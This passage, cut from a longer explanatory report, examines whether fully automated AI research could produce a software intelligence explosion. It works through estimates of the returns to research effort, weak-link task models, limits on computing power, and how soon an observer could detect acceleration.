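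The observer records the waiting times between improvements and then decides which of the two processes produced them. To keep the chance of error at or below a chosen level in both cases, the observer needs about this many improvements:

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

The value of z depends on the error level and is 1.645 for 5%. Each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, which equals p − 1 times the logarithm of the improvement factor.

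If each improvement is 10% and p − 1 = 0.39, the value from Chan and colleagues' example, then ℓ = 0.39 × log 1.1 = 0.037, so improvements become about 3.8% more frequent each time. The first part of the formula is 3.19 and the second is 8.98, which gives n ≈ 29, compared with the exact answer of 30.

Together, these 30 improvements take an average of 11.4 months, and the whole explosion takes 17 months. By then, software quality has risen about 17-fold and improvements arrive about every six days, compared with every 19 at the start.

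It takes this long because a single random wait provides very little evidence. The tenth improvement is expected only about 30% sooner than under steady growth, while individual waits often differ from their average by much more. The total evidence grows roughly as the cube of the number of improvements, so the last ten of the 30 provide about 70% of it.

The size of the improvements makes a large difference:

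| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time of decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer can detect an explosion early if progress comes in many small improvements, because random variation averages out. If progress comes in doublings, the observer can be confident only when about 90% of the expected time has passed.

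The ideal observer sees every improvement and the exact moment it arrives, and knows that all improvements are the same size, what the original rate of progress was, when the possible acceleration began and how strong it would be. A real observer would know much less. Li and colleagues estimate, without proof, that an observer who lacked only the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. For improvements of 10%, that means about 46, almost 14 months into the 17. If the strength of the acceleration were also unknown, no fixed number of improvements would be enough to detect every possible explosion, because the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak.

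People outside the companies mostly see finished models, each of which combines many improvements made at unknown times. The trend in Time Horizon 1.1 is based on only 11 record-setting models, and each model's horizon could be wrong by a factor of two.

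## How large are the returns to AI research effort?

Most estimates of r, the returns to AI research effort, are somewhat above 1. With r above 1, each doubling of software quality would take less time than the one before if AI systems did all the research. But the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the best-documented error makes them too high. Correcting it would bring most of them down to about 1 or below.

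Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold of r = 1 with an example. An AI system writes one research paper a month, and its first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two such systems on the same chips. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples each time while the number of systems only doubles. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the number of systems would become infinite after eight months if the pattern continued. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.6 when the work triples and about 1.7 when it rises by half.

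### Dividing one growth rate by another

Researchers can estimate r from human research, before AI has automated any of it. When growth is steady, r in Jones's equation equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured software quality by how little computing power Stockfish needs to play at a given strength, and research effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23% a year, so r = 55/23, or about 2.4.

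This answer is probably about three times too high. Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole equation to 255 data points and found λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.83 (standard error 0.15). With those values, if testing grows by 23% a year, efficiency can grow by only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, partly because its developers added a neural network in 2020, which caused a sudden jump. Dividing growth rates works only once growth has become steady, which can take many years.

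For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They combined this rate with broad starting assumptions, which alone allowed r to range from 0.03 to 37, and measured effort by the number of people publishing in each field.

| Field | Software efficiency doubles every | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
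| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

A field can progress slowly and still have high returns to research effort. SAT solvers improved far more slowly than computer vision but have a higher r, because the number of people working on them grew even more slowly. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the equation or the measure of effort is wrong.

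In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill used the same method with counts of published papers and added language models. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both of which include values well below 1.

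Forethought's best guess for r was about 1 to 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where computing power stops growing. These ranges are hardly independent evidence, because they rely mainly on the estimates by Erdil and colleagues. Forethought also made its own rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second would put r at about 4, but as the chess example shows, such a simple calculation can be far off.

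Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022, which are closer to the research that matters. The company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because it made up about two-thirds of research costs, which implies that total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. The ratio of the logarithm of this efficiency growth to the logarithm of the growth in effort gives an r of about 0.96, roughly half the 1.9 they estimated for language models from paper counts in the same essay.

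### How fast would progress accelerate?

The earlier example from Chan and colleagues, in which fully automated research becomes ten times as fast, uses the three paper-based estimates. Averaging across the fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

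For the pace to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39 = 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software alone has been improving the efficiency of training. The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The next table keeps λ at 1.40 and varies β to show the effect of lower returns.

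| r | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Gain in software quality after 17 months | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.01 | 24% shorter | about 500-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 1.40 | the same | about 14-fold | 3.4 years |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 27% longer | about 8-fold | 10.8 years |

At r = 1, the pace never rises above today's. At r = 0.8, it falls to about a ninth of today's after software quality has doubled nine times. All three values lie within the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

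Growth can stay fast for a while even as it slows. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 in which full automation has cut the doubling time to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

The 17-month figure also depends on the separate values of λ and β, which are much harder to estimate from the data than their ratio. If software quality and research effort both grow exponentially, any pair of values with the same ratio fits equally well. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6 to allow for duplicated work. With λ = 0.6 and the same r of 1.39, β is 0.43 and each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. The pace would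 then take about 37 months to rise tenfold instead of 17, giving society more than twice as long to respond.

### Forethought's simulation

The same Forethought paper simulates what happens after an AI company automates all its research while its computing power stays fixed. It starts from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusts that figure step by step.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
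| Estimate for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to find easy improvements for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The final figure is lower than the first only because the downward adjustments happen to outweigh the upward ones, and several of the adjustments are little more than guesses. The second row, for example, doubles r because small machine learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought allows r to be up to three times higher or lower than 1.2, so the simulation draws it from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, uniformly on a log scale. About 58% of the draws are above 1, which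 gives the paper's roughly 60% chance of accelerating progress.

The initial speed-up is another input to the simulation. Forethought assumes that the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labour but much less than 900 times the progress, because the systems duplicate some of each other's work and share the same computing power. In Forethought's equation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast involves no extra duplication and gives another factor of 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers who answered a survey expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, which Forethought converts to an average of about 10 for software. Forethought uses a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

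The last major input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ calculations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, AI training could become 100 to a million times as efficient before it matched human learning. It could also surpass human learning, which may be far from ideal because people see relatively little data and spend much of their time on things unrelated to AI research. Forethought estimates that 6 to 16 factors of ten of improvement remain in total, but says this involves a fair amount of guesswork. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

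With the median values, most of the speed-up comes from the eightfold jump at the start, and the feedback loop adds little. The pace of progress rises by only 0.3% when research labour rises by 1%, so at r = 1.2 each doubling takes 3% less time than the last. The returns also fall below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress then starts to slow.

This also helps explain the main results. The table compares Forethought's probabilities with a calculation in which software progress stays at its initial speed and never reaches a limit. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress.

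| Outcome | Simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of AI progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year probabilities are almost the same without feedback. They mostly reflect the guess that automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, so a sceptic about r would learn very little from them. The four-month probabilities are much higher with feedback, because only an accelerating loop can produce so much progress in so short a time.

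Forethought tested two variants. Allowing time to retrain each new system barely changed the results. Letting AI speed up research gradually before full automation raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, but this variant also started with higher returns and more room for improvement. Forethought trusts only the rough conclusion that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast, but could not be thirty times as fast without a new paradigm.

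### How much progress came from bigger computers?

All these estimates come from years when computing power grew very quickly. If software improved partly because developers had more computing power, the estimates overstate how much researchers contributed, and r would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To test this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed important innovations from a small modern model, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested made the model only about eight times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that language models used before 2017. When innovations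 from other studies were added, the total gain at small scale was still less than 100-fold.

Most of the missing progress comes from innovations that help more as models grow. The most important is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance, 29 times at a more demanding level, and about 77 times with the amount of computing power that developers used in 2017. Developers could increase the advantage this much just by training larger models, and the computing power used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. By 2023, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

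This could easily move r across the threshold. A 22,000-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings, while a 100-fold gain is 6.6. If only the smaller gain was due to research effort, software quality grew less than half as fast as the estimates assume. Because r is calculated by dividing that growth rate by the growth rate of research effort, it would also be less than half as large. Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 0.9.

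Estimates from computer vision suggest a correction of similar size. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months when it allowed for all scales of computing power, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months at a fixed level of performance. Forethought uses the ratio of these doubling times to adjust for a fixed scale of hardware, which cuts r by 44%.

Halving r may be too large a correction, though. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated a long way to reach the scale of 2023. Automated researchers would also start with far more computing power than those experiments used, and could look for ideas that work well at that scale. Human researchers had little reason to do this, because they expected to have much more computing power a year later. The finding is strong evidence that the historical estimates are too high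 for a world with fixed computing power, but weaker evidence of how far too high they are.

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI multiplies only the labour, r falls by a factor of three, which would put all their central estimates below 1. The size of this effect is very uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025) measured it in two ways in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite results.

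### Counting researchers and counting progress

The number of authors or papers is a poor measure of research effort. It leaves out people who train models but publish nothing, and it's hard to know which fields to include. Transformers, for example, use a technique called residual connections that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the people who improved language models. But including everyone in computer vision would add many people whose work had nothing to do with language.

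How broadly research effort is counted affects the estimate of r, because new fields grow quickly from a small base. A narrow count tends to show fast growth in effort and so a low r, while a broader count that includes slower-growing fields gives a higher r. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic research could raise their company-based estimate for this reason.

A basic test for any measure of effort is whether it predicts progress better than assuming effort has no effect. For the US economy, the number of researchers failed this test, because Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero. For computer chess, the measure of effort was the number of tests run, and it passed, but with only modest evidence. Even a pass doesn't prove that effort caused the progress, because people may put more work into a program when it looks promising. The test can't be run for the AI fields,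 because an average rate of progress is too little data.

The measures of progress, by contrast, probably make estimates of r too low. They cover the efficiency of the main training run but leave out most of what developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual improvements of this kind often had the same effect as five times as much training, and occasionally a hundred times as much. The measures also leave out new abilities. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, so a more capable system could add more to research effort than its efficiency suggests.

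Training efficiency is also an imperfect measure, because the loop depends on how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, and that depends on the efficiency of running a model. Forethought reckons that making training four times as efficient makes running a model two to four times as efficient. With this correction alone, its starting estimate of 1.4 falls to about 1, and later improvements bring it back up to between 1 and 2.

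These errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much. The threshold of 1 is well within the remaining range of estimates. Tadepalli reaches a similar result with a different model, in which efficiency progress is close to the threshold for a software intelligence explosion, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations.

### Is runaway growth implausible in principle?

Some critics think diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely whatever these estimates show. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis needs strong evidence because it requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time. Experience in other fields suggests that it won't, since good ideas usually become harder to find.

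The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools for making more discoveries. The resources devoted to science have also grown exponentially. Yet Chollet thinks progress has been roughly linear, because each advance makes the next one harder and larger numbers of people are harder to coordinate.

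The model already includes diminishing returns, as β, so their existence alone doesn't rule out runaway growth. Critics would have to show that ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. That is probably true for the US economy as a whole, but the estimates for software are too close to the threshold to support the claim.

Chollet's comparison also leaves out that better science gives scientists better tools but doesn't produce more scientists. The feedback in past science was therefore much weaker than it would be if research were fully automated. Progress in computer chips stayed exponential, rather than growing even faster, for the same reason. Whether science has progressed linearly also depends on how progress is measured.

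Thorstad's point about evidence is harder to answer. An r above 1 today wouldn't sustain a long explosion unless r stayed above 1 as software improved, and r must eventually fall as software nears its physical limits. Forethought replies that there is no particular reason for those limits to lie just above human ability. That is a good reason not to assume the acceleration would end early, but it isn't evidence that r would stay high, and the historical data cover only improvements people have already found.

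### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical analysis of the existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measure how much each improved an algorithm. Random allocation would separate the effect of computing power from that of research effort, which can't be done with historical data because both grew together. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, fixed computing power would be less of an obstacle.

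Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, automated researchers could make progress with many small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues have run a version of this test on past innovations, but only with small models. A third set of experiments would hold algorithms fixed while changing the training data, to measure how much "software" progress comes from better data. If most of it does, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, though AI systems might also become good at producing data.

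The most informative tests would be very expensive, because finding out whether an idea works at the largest scale takes a training run of that size. Only a few companies can afford one, and they also have records that outsiders lack. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. This would allow much better estimates of r without new experiments.

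## Can research tasks that AI cannot do keep progress steady?

Research tasks that AI can't yet do can limit progress to exponential growth, but only while AI takes over those tasks gradually. If it takes them over fast enough and becomes cheap enough to run, growth can become explosive even while people still do some of the work. Recent but weak data suggest that the cost of running AI is more likely to prevent explosive growth than the tasks it can't yet do are.

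The models so far treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any great one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one doesn't always make up for doing less of another. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

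### How the slowest tasks set the pace

Suppose a research project needs 100 tasks, each of which takes a person one hour. AI then learns to do 90 of them a thousand times faster. Those 90 tasks now take about five minutes, but the other ten still take ten hours. The project takes 10.09 hours instead of 100, so research is only 9.9 times as fast. Even if AI did the 90 tasks instantly, research would be only 10 times as fast.

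The example assumes that every project needs the tasks in fixed proportions, but researchers could do more of the cheap tasks and fewer of the expensive ones, perhaps by running a hundred extra simulations to save an hour of careful design. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily they can substitute one kind of task for another. If the price of one kind falls by 1% relative to another, the ratio in which researchers use them shifts toward the cheaper kind by about σ%. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed. If σ is below 1, even unlimited amounts of some tasks bring only limited progress while others remain scarce. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. If σ is 1 or above, this limit disappears.

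Suppose AI does a share α of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and the human researchers L all move to the remaining tasks. Research effort can then rise to at most

L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

With 90% of tasks automated, the maximum gain is 10-fold at σ = 0 and 100-fold at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, people gain a factor of ten by concentrating on the remaining tenth of the tasks, and another factor of ten by using plentiful AI work in place of scarce human work. At σ = 0.83, the maximum is about 760,000-fold, so the remaining tasks would hardly limit progress. Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks. Models of AI-driven growth usually set it between 0.5 and 0.67.

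In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) calculates how much such weak links would limit progress when the research budget is fixed. If σ = 0.5 and a third of the budget goes to machines and other non-labour costs, infinite productivity on all the tasks that machines now do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of those tasks, again with infinite productivity, and the rest needed equipment such as telescopes, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

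The gains are much larger if machines also take over human tasks. Infinitely productive machines could make progress up to four times as fast if they took over 25% of the human tasks, and up to 225 times as fast if they took over 90%. The share of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how good it is at them. Benjamin Jones expects the limits to be loosest in fields like pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and tightest in fields like drug development that depend on experiments.

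### Gradual automation can keep growth exponential

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones add weak links to Jones's growth equation. Machines do some research tasks, people do the rest, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. If automation advances once and then stops, researchers concentrate on fewer tasks and research effort rises, but growth eventually returns to its old rate.

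The result is different if machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining tasks every year. At q = 10%, people do about 90% of tasks after one year, 82% after two and 74% after three. Even if the number of researchers never changes, the number per remaining task grows exponentially. As long as machines are plentiful, so that people remain the constraint, the steady growth rate is

g = λ·(n + q/(1−σ))/β

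Here n is the growth rate of the human workforce, as before, and Aghion and colleagues set λ to 1. Without automation, the formula reduces to the earlier λn/β, so automation has the same effect as faster growth in the number of researchers. With a fixed human workforce, λ = β = 1, σ = 0.5 and q = 10%, technology grows by 20% a year.

In this example, machines do more than 99% of research tasks after 46 years, yet growth never accelerates. A rising share of automated research therefore does not by itself indicate an explosion.

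Growth does explode if machines do every task. Research effort then depends on the stock of machines, which grows along with technology, and growth is hyperbolic if β is below 1. If σ equals 1, automating a large enough share of tasks also makes growth explode. But if σ is below 1 and the automated share stops short of 100%, the tasks left to humans eventually hold back growth.

There is some historical evidence for weak links. Aghion and colleagues estimate that computers became roughly a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Charles Jones found that the earlier growth model wrongly implied that a century of better research tools should have sped up growth. Weak links help resolve this problem because, if σ is below 1, better tools for the same tasks bring smaller and smaller gains.

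Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that 87% of American businesses' productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines improving just as fast. The estimate depends on asking ChatGPT which tasks people automated in each period, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

Aghion and colleagues assume the pace of automation, q, instead of explaining it, which is the main gap in their model. Better AI might automate tasks faster, which would raise q and make growth accelerate. Jones and Tonetti include this feedback for the whole economy and find that growth accelerates for at least 50 years, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income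 in their model becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

### Why AI must become both more capable and cheaper to run

Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research itself, holding the number of researchers and the amount of computing power fixed. *Capability*, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work one unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it could already do, this counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli treats doing a task better and doing it with less computing power as interchangeable.

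The next table shows how the two combine when σ = 0.5. AI labour is the total work AI systems can supply, measured as a multiple of the human staff. Research effort is measured relative to what the staff could do alone.

| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, increasing its labour from 10 to 1,000 barely helps, because people can't keep up with the other half. If AI labour stays at 10, making AI capable of more than 90% of tasks adds little, because the same computing power has to be spread over more tasks.

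To derive a condition for an explosion, Tadepalli assumes that each 1% rise in software quality A increases the AI labour that the same chips provide by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. These assumptions imply two ceilings on research effort.

The first ceiling is the total amount of labour. Research effort E can't exceed the work of all people and AI systems, and since the number of people is fixed, this total eventually grows in proportion to A^η, where A is software quality. The growth rate of software quality is g = δ·E^λ·A^(−β), so it can't rise faster than A^(λη−β). If λη is below β, growth must slow down.

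The second ceiling comes from the tasks that only humans can do. By the earlier formula, research effort is at most L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)). The human share 1−α equals A^(−μ), so this maximum is L·A^(μ/(1−σ)), and the growth rate can rise no faster than A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β).

Growth can keep accelerating only if both exponents are positive:

- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ/(1−σ) > β

These conditions are also sufficient, because research effort eventually grows in proportion to whichever ceiling rises more slowly. Here the tool feedback strength φ is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ), so the two conditions together are equivalent to the earlier condition λφ > β.

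Neither condition can make up for the other. If efficiency improves quickly but capability improves slowly, a company has an enormous number of AI workers that are idle until people finish the tasks AI can't do. In the opposite case, AI can do nearly everything, but the number of AI workers grows too slowly to compensate for ideas getting harder to find.

An explosion can also happen without full automation. In this model, people still do some tasks at every level of software quality, but an explosion is possible if the share they do shrinks fast enough.

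### What recent data imply

Tadepalli divides the left side of each condition by β, which gives two kinds of returns. Both have to be above 1 for an explosion.

| | Efficiency returns, λη/β | Capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β) |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Share of simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Efficiency returns, like the estimates of r discussed earlier, are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli uses 92% a year for growth in efficiency and 86% a year for growth in the staff of leading AI companies, both continuously compounded, which gives returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

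The 92% is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to a study of the prices of openly available models, which found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after allowing for better hardware. A sixth goes to efficiency gains that don't depend on the scale of training, which Tadepalli takes from the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. These gains were only 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023. If that figure alone were right, efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and an explosion could not happen.

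Dividing growth rates also works only when growth is steady, as the computer chess example showed. The staff numbers mostly cover the hiring boom since late 2022, and the price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli acknowledges that the periods don't match.

To account for these uncertainties, Tadepalli runs 200,000 simulations that vary six inputs. Both conditions hold in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

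Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, which makes efficiency the more likely obstacle to an explosion. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, while one occurs in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest.

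### From time horizons to a share of automated work

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is the share of working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

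This requires knowing how research work divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that the distribution of work across tasks longer than four hours follows a *Pareto tail*, a power law in which the share of work in tasks longer than T hours is proportional to T^(−k). A larger k means that long tasks make up less of the work. The estimate is k = 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon cuts the share of work left to humans to 2^(−1.31), or 40%, of what it was.

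With a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon grows at a continuously compounded rate of 193% a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to computing power. Multiplying the software part by k gives the rate at which software progress shrinks the human share, about 116% a year. Dividing that rate by 1−σ, with σ = 0.61, and then by the 86% growth in research staff gives capability returns of about 3.45.

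The estimate of k is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from 96 METR tasks with measured human times, of which only 15 take longer than four hours and the longest takes 18.5 hours. The latest time horizons are already around 40 hours, so the estimate must be extrapolated to tasks longer than any in the data. If the tail starts at one hour instead of four, k falls from 1.31 to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work.

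The true value could well be closer to the lower figure. METR chose these tasks to test AI systems, not to represent the work of an AI company, and the calculation excludes most of its longest tasks because nobody had measured how long they take people. Both facts would make long tasks look rarer than they are in real research. However, k = 0.52 would still give capability returns of about 1.4 if the other inputs kept their central values. The capability condition fails only if other inputs are unfavourable too, for example if σ is close to zero.

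A more basic problem is the assumption that only length makes a task hard for AI. Choosing which experiment is worth running may take a person ten minutes and still be too hard for a system with a 40-hour time horizon. If AI remained unable to do even a small share of such tasks, the human share would stop shrinking and the capability condition would fail, however fast the time horizon grew. METR found that none of the evaluations that AI models designed for it were useful, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

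### Why 49% is not the probability of an explosion

The 49% is the share of simulations in which both conditions hold, and it depends on the input ranges Tadepalli chose. These ranges are meant to cover the published evidence, not to show how likely each value is. Tadepalli says the data are too noisy, and too focused on the past, to support a precise probability.

The figure is also sensitive to small choices because the central estimate of efficiency returns is so close to 1. For example, Tadepalli measures research effort mainly by the number of staff. If the measure also included computing power for experiments, research effort would have grown by about 115% a year instead of 86%. The central estimate of efficiency returns would fall to 0.8, and returns would be above 1 in only about 29% of simulations, so both conditions could hold in at most that share.

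All the simulations also assume that the model is right. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research, which would make an explosion less likely. It counts AI systems' having better judgment about research directions than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it can't describe a company that has automated all of its research. These last two limits could make an explosion look less likely than it is. A real probability would have to account for all of this.

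The conditions also describe the long run, after software quality has become very high. Progress could speed up for years before one of the ceilings slowed it down.

### Research gains beyond AI's reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe the limits of AI in a different way. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them eventually, while AI picks faster and more cheaply but only up to a certain height. Let v be the share of apples within AI's reach, H the amount of picking that people have done and M the amount AI has done, both adjusted for speed. The share of apples left on the tree is

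v·e^(−H−M) + (1−v)·e^(−H)

If v is 60% and AI works alone, it quickly picks the low apples but leaves the other 40%, however long it continues. If people have already picked until 37% remain (H = 1), AI can bring this down to 15%. People then have to pick the rest, reducing what is left by the same percentage per hour as before.

Each new generation of AI therefore brings a one-off gain, whereas in the standard models it permanently raises the rate of progress. Running the same system twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already made most of the improvements the system can find. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that by March 2026, this one-off gain was worth between a week and a month of professional work.

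Their examples come from efforts to train small language models faster. An AI agent set up by the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy considered the changes real improvements but not novel research. In a public contest to train a model as good as GPT-2 in the shortest time, two improvements from AI systems saved about 1% each, while a new training method that people invented saved 21%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the human invention came in 2024, when the code was much less refined. All of these results predate the newest models, which can do better.

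The loop can still sustain itself in this model if picking apples makes AI taller. Suppose each percentage point of apples picked raises AI's reach by 1.5 points. If each extra point of reach exposes another point of apples, a one-point gain in reach leads to a gain of 1.5 points in the next generation, then 2.25, and improvement accelerates. If the apples higher up are only half as dense, each gain is 75% of the one before, and an initial one-point gain adds up to only four points in total. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current systems, which nobody has measured. Cunningham and Shetty present this version only as a proof of concept.

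AI's height in this model corresponds roughly to capability in Tadepalli's. The model has no equivalent of efficiency, because Cunningham and Shetty assume that AI labour is abundant. If Tadepalli's calibration is right, efficiency is the more likely obstacle to an explosion, and their model omits it.

But their model includes a limit that Tadepalli's doesn't. Tadepalli measures software quality with a single number, so many shallow improvements can add up to the same progress as one deep one. In the apple tree model, the shallow improvements run out, so they can't substitute for deep ones. Each increase in capability would then bring a one-off gain. If new generations arrived at regular intervals and each brought the same percentage gain, progress would look like an ordinary exponential, even if AI found more of the improvements each year.

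## What difference do computing power and hardware make?

A shortage of computing power could limit software progress to a few times today's pace, or it could make little difference until software has improved enormously. The best available data support either conclusion, depending on whether researchers must test new ideas at the scale of the largest models. AI could also help make better chips and more of them. That would add hardware to the feedback loop, which can produce runaway growth even if software research alone would slow down.

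### Why more researchers might not be enough

AI companies use chips in research to train the final model, run experiments and run AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and that final training runs used the other 10%.

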